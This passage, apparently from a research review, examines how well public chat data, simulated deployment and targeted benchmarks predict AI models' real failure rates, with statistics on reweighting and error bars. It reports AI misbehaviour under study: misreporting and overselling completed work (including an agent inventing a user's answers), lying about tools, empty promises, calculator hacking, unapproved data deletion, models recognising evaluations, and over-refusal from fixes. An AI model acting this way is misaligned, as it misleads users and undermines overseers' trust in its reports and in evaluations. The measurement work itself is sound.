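| Average error with WildChat | Roughly 3 (for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) | 2.44 |
| Average error with recent ChatGPT data | Not reported | 1.75 |
| Average error for misalignment categories, if the judge sees the model's reasoning | 3.6 | 2.5 |
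| The same, if the judge doesn't see it | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Comparing models within a category | Average rank correlation of 0.57 | Right about the better of two models 63.9% of the time |

In both analyses, each model wrote a new final reply to each conversation in a random sample from WildChat. The results therefore support using WildChat as a whole, but they don't validate benchmarks such as WildBench, which keep only a small, deliberately difficult selection. Sheahan and Carroll also used only conversations from May 2024 or earlier, before most of the bursts of template traffic.

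The average error, a factor of 2.44, is surprisingly small given that the conversations were two to three years old. If a model misbehaves in 50 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would put the number at about 20 or 122. This is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that affects one reply in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000, but far too coarse to check a company's claim that it has cut a failure rate by a third.

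Individual forecasts can also be much worse than the average. In the June analysis, 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. With a forecast of 10 in 100,000, the actual rate could be 2 or 80 in 100,000. The forecasts were still informative, because the actual rates spanned four orders of magnitude and correlated with the forecasts at 0.65.

WildChat was less useful for comparing models. It correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, clearly above the 50% expected by chance. The three models are closely related, so the differences between them may often have been too small to detect with an error of 2.44.

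The gap between 2.44 and 1.75 may come partly from how the prompts were sampled, not only from WildChat's contents. Williams and colleagues describe drawing random *messages* from the private data but random *conversations* from WildChat, and using the end of each conversation. The tested reply may therefore come later in the conversation in one sample than in the other. Drawing WildChat prefixes by message would show whether this matters.

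Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to spot. Average errors rose only modestly when the judge couldn't see the reasoning, and in the July analysis the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the June analysis, accuracy suffered most for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident answer doesn't show that the model had doubts.

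### Prefix error and environment error

A forecast can be wrong because the sampled conversations differ from those the new model will meet, which is prefix error. It can also be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, which is environment error. Once GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by running GPT-5.4 on them in the simulator:

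forecast ÷ actual rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ actual rate)

GPT-5.4 writes the replies throughout, so the two simulations differ only in their conversations. Comparing their rates gives the prefix error. Comparing the simulated and actual rates for GPT-5.4's own conversations gives the environment error. The two errors can cancel out. If the older conversations double the rate and the simulator halves it, the forecast matches the actual rate despite both errors.

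Calculator hacking is the clearest case of environment error. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues found that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error.

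The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. Before that, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had described the method as experimental and its biases as sometimes significant. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had run GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and measured a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment.

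These results matter for WildChat because replacing the conversations changes only the prefixes. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with OpenAI's own production safety systems on both WildChat and real traffic. An outside evaluator who calls the same model through its public interface may have a different system prompt, different tools and fewer safeguards. The average error of 2.44 shows how well WildChat works when OpenAI runs the test, and an outsider's error could be considerably larger.

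Comparing two simulations avoids part of this problem. OpenAI forecast the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol by running both models on the same kind of conversations in the same simulator. If the simulator halves both models' rates, say from 40 and 60 to 20 and 30, the forecast of a 50% increase is still correct. Outsiders can do the same with any two models they can access. The comparison fails if the simulator changes one model's rate proportionally more than the other's. This might happen if a missing tool prevents a fault that only one of them has.

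Actual failure rates also change during a single model's deployment, and for the typical category they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to ChatGPT's system prompt and similar adjustments. A forecast that is right for the first two weeks after a release can therefore be wrong a month later, even though the model is the same.

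### Failures that involve tools

Failure rates on WildChat prompts predict deployment rates least reliably for the failures that matter most in agents. Sheahan and Carroll identify six of their 19 categories as most relevant to agentic tasks: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. They report that "raw multiplicative errors were about 37× larger" for these six than for the other categories.

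The figure of 37 is hard to interpret because it can't be a ratio of multiplicative errors. Such errors are never less than 1, so the six categories would have to average at least 37, and the eight misalignment categories that include them would average at least 28. Sheahan and Carroll report an average of only 3.6 for those eight. The 37 may instead compare absolute gaps between forecast and actual rates, which would tend to be larger for these six categories because they are more common. In GPT-5.4's traffic, they occurred about six times as often on average as the other categories that both analyses tracked.

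The six categories also did significantly worse on a statistical score that allows for chance variation in rare events, although that score, too, penalises errors more heavily in common categories. The results suggest that WildChat predicts these failures less well, but they don't show that an agent's failure rate will be 37 times the forecast.

Even these errors come from an easier test than predicting coding agents' failures, since the actual rates are from ChatGPT conversations and exclude Codex. A ChatGPT user may trigger a web search or two, while a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls and change files as it works. Neither analysis shows how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's failures.

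WildChat prompts can reveal some tool misuse when the request alone is enough to provoke it. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in deployment. The chatbots that originally received these prompts had no browser, but an arithmetic question from 2023 can still lead a newer model to misuse its browser. WildChat prompts alone are not enough to reproduce failures that depend on a broken test or a half-finished edit.

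### Simulating the tools

To forecast an agent's behaviour, evaluators need realistic responses from its tools, but giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage they want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate these responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each.

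The simulating model had four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could give the same result when the new model made the same tool call;
- a copy of the codebase from the time of the session, in which it could run many commands for real;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated version of each final turn and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation was slightly less convincing in later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, which chose the simulated version in 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

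There is also some evidence that simulations can predict failure rates, which looking realistic doesn't guarantee. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also reports that the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' actual use then found increases of similar size.

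None of this tested public data. The simulator relied on private codebases, tool records and network services, and WildChat contains nothing comparable. The sessions also came from employees of one AI company, and OpenAI warns that the results don't directly measure risk for outside users. *SWE-chat* is a more promising public source for such a simulation, because its sessions include tool calls and come from public repositories. Somebody with access to a coding agent's production traffic would still have to check the forecasts.

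### Can models tell that it's a test?

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so prompts from real conversations have an advantage if they don't look like test prompts. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.1% of simulated deployment transcripts as evaluations, close to the 5.38% for production conversations. For conventional evaluations, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100% across groups.

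The conventional evaluations included SWE-bench, a mathematics competition, and tests for scheming and cheating. Most were recognizable as evaluations from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Most of the production conversations that GPT-5.2 misidentified as evaluations came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

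GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of production conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations. Recognising a transcript as a test when asked is therefore much more common than raising the possibility unprompted.

These simulations used recent ChatGPT conversations, so the 5.1% doesn't directly apply to WildChat. The indirect evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses WildChat prompts as its examples of real use and finds that a simple classifier can separate them from test prompts using a model's internal activity. But the classifier may be detecting differences in subject or style, and the result doesn't show that a model would mistake a WildChat conversation for a current one.

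*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluation transcripts from real conversations. It used 746 transcripts, and the real ones came from several public sources, including WildBench. A model's score is how often it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, so they could often tell the difference, but much less reliably than GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's comparison.

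The same study found a problem with reusing old conversations. Transcripts with replies by Claude models generally looked more like real use than transcripts with replies by GPT or Gemini models, whichever model was judging. This difference remained even after the judging model had rewritten up to the last nine messages. Earlier replies evidently still affect how realistic a transcript looks when the final reply is new. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models can sometimes tell that earlier replies attributed to them aren't their own. The same could happen with the old replies in WildChat, but not with prefixes that consist of a single user message.

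Simulated agent sessions may be getting easier to recognise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from a mixture of models, so some of the gap may reflect how readily each model mentions such awareness in its reasoning. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was about 57% on tasks where neither model showed awareness of being evaluated, so that awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result.

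Real use can also look like a test. According to a reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real and simulated sessions. Benchmark makers who build agent tasks around WildChat messages may add stronger cues, such as a folder with only three tidy files or a precise output format for the verifier. The low rate at which models recognize untouched conversations as tests may therefore not carry over to augmented ones.

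### The same judge on both sides

GPT-5 Thinking labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so the reported forecast errors measure how closely the failure rates from its two sets of labels agree. If it missed half of all failures in both sets, both rates would be half their true values, but the forecast would look just as accurate.

When a judge wrongly flags both simulated and real replies, forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a model really fails in 5 of every 100,000 simulated replies and 20 of every 100,000 real ones, so the forecast is off by a factor of 4. If the judge also wrongly flags 10 replies per 100,000 in each set, the measured rates become 15 and 30, and the forecast appears to be off by only a factor of 2. For rare failures, a few mistakes are enough to have this effect. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000,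 which is more than GPT-5.4's measured rate for self-harm, extremism or claims of background work.

Williams and colleagues used judges that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that the labels may be imperfect. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the judge for fabricated facts is known to be less precise than others. If an outside evaluator used a different judge from OpenAI's, and the two disagreed as much as K-Bench's judges did about overclaiming, the difference could be larger than the error from using WildChat.

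### Other companies' models

All the deployment rates in these studies come from OpenAI's models. WildChat may predict failures in those models especially well because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts failures as well for other companies' models, and encourage those companies to run the same check on their own traffic.

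Sheahan and Carroll offer some indirect evidence. They collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, including OpenAI. They then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of categories. For 11 of the models, they could compare the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations that target serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

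This is surprising, because Petri tests for behaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight, while many WildChat conversations are short and mundane. About 3% of the sampled conversations were just a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations. WildChat prompts may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also shows in high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about what to refuse, which WildChat prompts also reveal. They don't know which is right. If the second explanation is correct, the agreement provides little evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour.

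Much of the agreement could also come from models improving over time. Newer models generally did better on both tests, so both would tend to rank models by release date. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would be a harder check on whether the two tests agree.

The judge might also favour OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is another OpenAI model and could share that bias. A judge from a different company would be a better check. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates.

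The match with Petri is much closer than WildChat's match with actual deployment rates in the July analysis, where results on WildChat prompts correctly predicted the better of two OpenAI models only 63.9% of the time. The July comparisons were harder because they covered single categories and closely related models. But they used actual deployment rates, which Sheahan and Carroll didn't have for the other three companies' models.

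## Why do targeted benchmarks report higher failure rates than ordinary use?

In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's judge flagged GPT-5.4 for lying about tools in about 0.2% of replies, and most other kinds of misbehaviour were rarer. Benchmarks that target a single kind of failure often report rates above 20%. Much of the gap is because every task in such a benchmark gives the model a chance to fail in that way, while few real requests do.

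If a failure can happen only when a suitable situation arises, the two rates are related as follows:

overall rate = share of conversations with an opportunity to fail × failure rate given an opportunity

Suppose 1 in 200 conversations includes a request for a reminder, and a model mishandles 40% of those requests. A benchmark of reminder requests will accurately report a failure rate of about 40%, and a random sample of conversations will just as accurately show this failure in about 0.2% of them.

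### Requests that invite a promise

*Empty Commitments* reports both kinds of rate. Tang and colleagues tested four small models on 293 requests for later action, none of them from chat logs. In the plainest setup, a general assistant with no tools, 45.9% of replies failed. In 37.2% of replies, the models made an empty commitment, a promise to do something later that nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry out. In another 8.7%, they claimed to have already taken the requested action.

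The table gives failure rates by kind of request, averaged over the general assistant and a customer-support agent. The support agent failed less often, which brings the overall average failure rate without a scheduling tool down to 38%.

| Kind of request | Example | Requests | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Paying the rent tomorrow | 93 | 28% | 3% |
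| Monitoring | Reporting when a software test finishes | 50 | 19% | 6% |
| Callback | Having somebody call about a charge | 50 | 24% | 14% |
| Later delivery | Sending a summary tomorrow morning | 50 | 47% | 4% |
| Memory | Remembering an allergy for next time | 50 | 82% | 62% |

So even the failure rate per opportunity depends on which opportunities the benchmark contains. A set of half reminders and half monitoring requests would have produced a rate of about 24%. Tang and colleagues used templates to bring the smaller categories up to 50 requests each, so the mix doesn't reflect how often people ask for each kind of help.

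Failure rates also depend on the product's tools. If the model has a scheduling tool, a reminder request is an ordinary task it can complete, and failures on reminders almost disappear. Memory requests remain difficult because a scheduling tool can't store anything for the next conversation.

The 45.9% failure rate includes some false alarms. Two people who labelled a sample of replies agreed with 69% of the failures that the automatic checker had flagged. Tang and colleagues calculate that the true rate is at least 31.5%, even if the checker missed no failures.

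### The same failure in WildChat

In an appendix, Tang and colleagues looked for these failures in the replies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to WildChat's users. The chatbots had no tools, so they could not keep any promise to act later. The researchers sampled 49,998 English messages with their replies and removed 630 in which users had connected the chatbot to software that carried out its commands, leaving 49,368. The checker examined all 6,569 replies with wording such as "I'll" or "I've set", plus a random 1,994 of the others. The researchers weighted the results by each model's share of the traffic.

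Outside the benchmark, replies contained 2.7 empty commitments and 0.3 false claims of completed action per 1,000 replies. Some contained more than one of these failures, so only 0.17% had any, compared with 45.9% in the benchmark.

Most of these were false alarms. People checked 49 of the detected promises and confirmed 7, and they confirmed 2 of the 9 detected false claims. The unconfirmed promises were mainly part of text the user had requested, such as a story or an email, or descriptions of what the model was about to do in the same reply. After correcting for false alarms, the rates are about 0.39 empty commitments and 0.08 false claims per 1,000 replies, a total of 0.47 failures. The benchmark's lower bound of 31.5% is several hundred times as high.

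The corrected WildChat rate is rough because it is based on nine confirmed failures, and nobody knows how many others the checker missed. The checker would have to have missed nearly all the failures in the data to close a gap this large.

Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to the requests, since few WildChat users asked for anything to happen later. But the models also differed. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the benchmark tested small open-weight models, most of them much newer. The choice of model can matter a great deal, since GPT-6.1 Sol failed on only 4.4% of the same 293 requests in the same setup.

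By the formula, if WildChat's chatbots had failed on 45.9% of opportunities, 0.47 failures per 1,000 replies would imply about one opportunity per 1,000 messages. If they had failed on only 4.4%, the same rate would imply about 11 opportunities per 1,000 messages. Opportunities would be rare in both cases, so their scarcity probably explains most of the gap. Tang and colleagues did not run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the benchmark, or the newer models on WildChat's messages. Either test would separate the effect of scarcity from the difference between models.

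A low overall failure rate can also go out of date as people learn what a product can do. Suppose requests to do something later grow from 0.1% to 5% of all requests, while a new model cuts the failure rate on them from 45.9% to 4.4%. Failures on these requests would still rise from 0.05% to 0.22% of all requests.

### Tests cut from real sessions

A benchmark can use real agent sessions and still give the model an opportunity to fail in every test. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, describe a system that builds such benchmarks from a collection of 252,557 sessions with Claude Code and OpenClaw. It works in four steps:

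1. A developer describes an undesirable behaviour, such as retrying a failed job without reading its error log.
2. Software searches the sessions for likely examples, and a language model checks whether the behaviour occurred.
3. The system cuts each confirmed session just before the behaviour, keeping everything that the agent needed to make a better choice.
4. The model under test writes the next reply. Three LLM judges score it from 0 to 5, and it passes if the average is at least 4.

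Nine models passed an average of 26.7% of the tests. Each test starts at a point where another agent had already gone wrong, so the 73.3% failure rate doesn't measure how often the models misbehave in real use.

To see how strong this selection can be, suppose an agent faces 1,000 decisions, of which 990 are easy, with a 1% chance of failure, and 10 are hard, with an 80% chance. It would fail about 18 times on average, a rate of 1.8%. Eight of those failures would come from hard decisions, so a benchmark built from the failures would be about 45% hard decisions, compared with 1% in real use. A second agent with the same chances of failure would fail on about 36% of the benchmark. Deployment simulation avoids this selection by cutting conversations at randomly chosen messages.

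A reply can also fail a test in *TraceDance* without repeating the bad behaviour. Min and colleagues report that 38.1% of the failed replies showed the behaviour, while 57.0% avoided it but didn't handle the situation well enough to pass. The judges couldn't clearly classify the rest. The behaviour appeared in roughly 28% of all replies (0.733 × 0.381), even though the situations were chosen because an agent had misbehaved in them.

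Min and colleagues state that their pass rates don't measure how often undesirable behaviours occur. For example, models passed only 0.6% of the tests about reading the log of a failed job. This is strong evidence that they handle this situation badly, but it doesn't show how often the situation arises.

### Measuring failures in the field

Field studies count failures in sessions that people started for their own purposes, so if a failure can occur only in rare situations, those situations are also rare in the study. These studies still need a rule for what counts as a failure.

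*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) counts only problems that developers visibly objected to. The study analysed 20,574 coding sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from chat histories that developers had published on GitHub. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. A second pass discarded nearly half of them, mostly because the log didn't show what the agent had done or the developer hadn't complained. This left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

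Most episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its work, for example by saying that a feature worked just before the developer found that it didn't. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the loss of user data.

The method misses problems that developers fixed silently or never noticed. This is a serious limitation for detecting false reports of success, because a developer who believes the report has no reason to object.

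*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an LLM judge, rather than complaints, to find overselling. The judge compared what agents told users in 4,788 SWE-chat sessions with the evidence in the log, such as test results and error messages. It marked a session for overselling if a reasonable user would have come away thinking the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than it was. It counted a case as severe if it had serious consequences or was flagrant. The judge found some overselling in 34.7% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

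In one mild case, an agent listed a new link on a web page under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page. In a severe case, an agent asked the user questions through a broken tool, which returned 16 empty answers. The agent replaced each one with an invented answer and saved them as the user's decisions.

### How definitions and units change the figures

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses much broader definitions of failure. The benchmark has about 7,400 tasks, such as completing a function or deleting a file, built from an existing collection of programming problems. An agent fails the file-reading measure if it misses any file on a fixed list or unnecessarily opens one outside it. The highest reported rate is 98.5%. Few developers would complain about every extra file an agent opens, so this figure isn't comparable to a rate of serious incidents.

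Another headline figure is that agents made unintended changes to users' input in 50.5% of cases. This matches the result for GPT-5 on code-writing tasks with smolagents, a framework for running agents. On those tasks, the measure counts only changes to the function's written description. Such changes may be unwelcome, but the phrase "modified the user's input" suggests a more serious problem.

The table shows how far apart the measurements are. Apart from the first row, they all come from real coding sessions.

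| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | Reading too few or too many files | Up to 98.5% of tasks |
| *SWE-chat* | The developer's next message pushes back | About 46% of prompts |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Any overselling | 34.7% of sessions |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | A confirmed problem that the developer objected to | 13.2 episodes per 100 user messages in code editors, 5.1 on the command line |
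| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | Damage that was hard to reverse | At most 0.05% of sessions |

Failure rates depend on what counts as a failure. Most of the command-line sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* come from SWE-chat, yet the rate of 5.1 episodes per 100 messages is about a ninth of SWE-chat's pushback rate. Each episode must be backed by quoted evidence of a specific problem, and several complaints about the same mistake can belong to one episode. SWE-chat counts any case where the next message pushes back, so it probably also includes many small corrections.

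**Severity.** Counting only severe cases reduces the overselling rate from 34.7% to 1.8%, with the same sessions and the same judge. The higher rate is relevant to someone deciding whether to check an agent's reports, while the lower one is closer to the rate of incidents a company might want to investigate.

Failure rates depend on whether failures are counted per session or per reply. A session counts as oversold if the agent makes even one misleading claim, including one it later corrects. SWE-chat's September version averages about 13 prompts per session. If each severe session contained only one severe claim, 1.8% of sessions would correspond to about 0.14% of prompts. The per-prompt figure is the one to compare with a chatbot benchmark that reports failures per reply.

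Field rates also depend on whose sessions the researchers examine. The same judge flagged overselling in only 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study, and severe overselling in 0.1%. The agents may have behaved better there, or the work may have given them fewer chances to overstate their success. Neither pair of rates would be a safe estimate for another company.

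### Comparing models and testing fixes

Targeted benchmarks are much more efficient for studying rare failures. At 0.47 failures per 1,000 replies, a researcher would need about 210,000 ordinary WildChat replies to find 100 failures. On the 293 requests in *Empty Commitments*, a small model produces about 134 failures on average.

Targeted benchmarks also make comparisons fairer, because every model faces the same situations. In the *SWE-chat* overselling data, Opus 4.7 oversold its work in 17.4% of sessions and Opus 4.6 in 34.5%, but developers had used the two models for different work, and there were only 46 sessions with Opus 4.7. Pushback rates are also hard to compare across models, because each prompt in *SWE-chat* received a reply from only one system.

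Fixed situations can give a stable ranking even when the rates depend on an arbitrary threshold. Min and colleagues found that models passed 8.1% of the tests that required a check before proceeding, but lowering the pass mark from 4 to 3 raised this to 26.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first overall under every rule they tried, though it didn't lead on every behaviour. When an error message explained how to fix the problem, Kimi-K3 passed 57.8% of the tests and Opus passed 27.8%.

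A comparison may still change with the test conditions, as the order of OpenHands and Claude Code did between OverEager-Gen's benchmark and *SNARE*.

Fixed conditions are especially useful for testing fixes, because researchers can change one thing and repeat the same requests. Tang and colleagues tried three fixes: telling the model the facts about when it runs, giving it strict instructions about promises and tools, and having it rewrite any reply that the checker flagged. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the general assistant. An unnecessary refusal is when the model declines something it had the tools to do.

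| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduling tool | Unnecessary refusals with a scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give strict instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite replies | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helped greatly when the model had no tools, but made almost no difference when it had a scheduler. Developers therefore need to test a fix with the product's tools. Rewriting looks best overall, but its advantage may be somewhat inflated because the same checker selected the replies to rewrite and scored the results.

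The proportional effect of a fix may carry over to real use better than the failure rate itself. Without tools, stating the facts cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0%, a 46% reduction. If it worked equally well on real requests for later action, the overall rate of these failures would also fall by 46%, however rare those requests were. To estimate how many failures this would prevent, a developer would also need to weight the benchmark rate by the share of such requests in real use.

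A targeted benchmark can't measure how a fix affects other conversations. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations gives the model an opportunity to make an empty promise, and strict instructions prevent 40 failures per 100 opportunities. That is 40 fewer failures per 100,000 conversations. If the same instructions made the model wrongly refuse 0.1% of ordinary requests, they would cause about 100 unnecessary refusals in the same conversations. A developer should therefore test the fix on a random sample of ordinary requests before adopting it.

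## How can benchmark rates be adjusted towards deployment?

A benchmark with the wrong mix of requests can still give a reasonable estimate of the deployment rate. The evaluator needs the failure rate for each type of request and the share of each type in real use. Statisticians call the adjustment post-stratification, and pollsters use it when, for example, a sample contains too many women:

deployment rate = sum over all types of (share of the type in real use × failure rate within the type)

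Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, describes how to adjust survey estimates by weighting each group's result by its share of the population. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends the same calculation for language-model benchmarks, with shares estimated from usage logs. It also suggests publishing separate scores for a few typical settings, such as consumer chat, office work and coding.

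In this invented example, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks has too many easy questions:

| Type of request | Benchmark share | Deployment share | Failure rate | Weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 70% | 30% | 1% | 0.43 |
| Edits to one file | 25% | 40% | 4% | 1.6 |
| Changes across many files | 5% | 30% | 12% | 6 |

The benchmark rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.3%. With the deployment shares, the rate is 0.30 × 1% + 0.40 × 4% + 0.30 × 12% = 5.5%. Weighting each task by its type's deployment share divided by that type's benchmark share gives the same result. Each task that changes many files then counts 14 times as much as each question.

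Evaluators can also weight prompts individually rather than by type. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) trains one model on an existing set of coding prompts and another on a new set, then weights each existing prompt using the probabilities the two models assign to it. This avoids arbitrary categories, but makes it harder for readers to check why a particular prompt has a high weight.

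### When reweighting works

The adjusted rate of 5.5% is right only if the deployment shares are right. If changes across many files made up 20% of real use instead of 30%, and questions made up 40%, the rate would be 4.4%. Few companies publish shares that outsiders could use. Two exceptions are the 23 categories of ChatGPT conversations and the mix of requests in the JetBrains sessions, but each applies to one product and period. The evaluator also has to sort the benchmark's prompts by the same rules that produced the published shares.

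Finer categories match the benchmark to deployment more exactly but leave fewer tasks in each category. With 23 subjects, five languages and three conversation lengths, there are 345 combinations, so 1,000 tasks would average about three per combination. A *Comment* (2007) on Gelman's paper raises this problem of groups with few or no samples. Deployment shares for the combinations may also be unavailable. Gelman describes the usual workaround, which is to match the shares for subject, language and length separately. The shares of the combinations can then still differ from real use, as with Trace2Eval's categories.

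Reweighting also assumes that a model fails equally often on benchmark requests and real requests of the same type, which is unlikely if the benchmark was filtered for difficulty, as WildBench was. If the model fails on only 6% of the multi-file changes that users request, the true deployment failure rate in the example is 3.7%, which reweighting the three types cannot reveal.

One way to adjust benchmark rates is to treat difficulty as another category. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark prompts in different writing styles and discards failed rewrites, which can leave too many easy questions. It therefore groups the original prompts by the average score of several models and restores each group's original share. This works because the original benchmark provides the shares to match. To match the difficulty of real use instead, an evaluator would need to run the same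 models on a sample of real requests.

Finally, reweighting can't account for types of request that the benchmark lacks. Suppose the three types in the example make up only 90% of real use, and nobody has tested the other 10%. The failure rate on the missing requests could be anything from 0% to 100%, so:

lowest possible rate = 0.90 × 5.5% + 0.10 × 0% = 5.0%

highest possible rate = 0.90 × 5.5% + 0.10 × 100% = 15.0%

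The gap of 10 percentage points equals the missing type's share of requests. More tasks of the three existing types would not narrow it, but even a small test of the missing type would narrow it considerably. If the model failed on 3 of 30 such requests, the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate would be about 2% to 27%. This would put the overall rate between roughly 5.2% and 7.6%, ignoring uncertainty about the other types.

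### What reweighting costs in precision

Weights make an estimate less precise because a few tasks end up determining much of the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,569, so the 1,000 tasks give about as much precision as 389 tasks drawn directly from real use. Reweighting 1,000 random conversations from the expanded WildChat to match ChatGPT's mix of categories would leave an effective sample of about 600. A health request would get a weight of about 5, and a data-analysis request about 0.08.

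The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can overstate the benchmark's precision. In the example, the highest weight falls on changes across many files, the task type with the most variable results. The benchmark has only 50 of these tasks, and the model fails on about six of them, but they account for 88% of the variance of the final estimate. The estimate of 5.5% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for 1,000 tasks drawn from real use. For this failure, the benchmark is therefore only about as precise as 240 such tasks.

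An ordinary standard error doesn't account for the precision lost when a rate is reweighted. In a simulated survey that Gelman reports, the true standard error for one question was 2.2 percentage points, while the formula that ignored the weights gave 1.2.

If the benchmark's maker knows the deployment shares in advance, they can avoid most of the loss by choosing how many tasks of each type to include. The best allocation makes each type's number of tasks proportional to its deployment share times the standard deviation of its results. With the same total of 1,000 tasks, this gives about 145 questions, 381 edits to one file and 474 changes across many files, and the standard error of the estimated deployment rate is 0.65 points.

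Reweighting sometimes changes results very little. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures gaps between what coding agents did and what they reported. Its sample overrepresented the most important facts, which made up 63.4% of the questions asked but 56.7% of the facts eligible for selection. Correcting this with weights between 0.88 and 2.38 increased the main gap by 0.0085. Publishing both the weighted and unweighted results, as that study does, shows readers how much the adjustment changes the estimate.

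### Grouping related prompts

Standard errors usually assume that prompts are independent, but two prompts from the same user often share a subject, a writing style and perhaps a badly configured project. Tasks made from the same seed, such as EDIT-Bench's translated problems, share even more.

Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 50 users, with 20 prompts each, and a model fails on 5% of them. If the failures are independent, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. If the model fails on either all or none of each user's prompts, the data amount to only 50 observations, and the standard error is 3.1 points. Most real cases are somewhere in between.

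*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for these cases. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of results in the same group. The term is positive if both results are above average or both are below it, so groups with similar results increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the added terms raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

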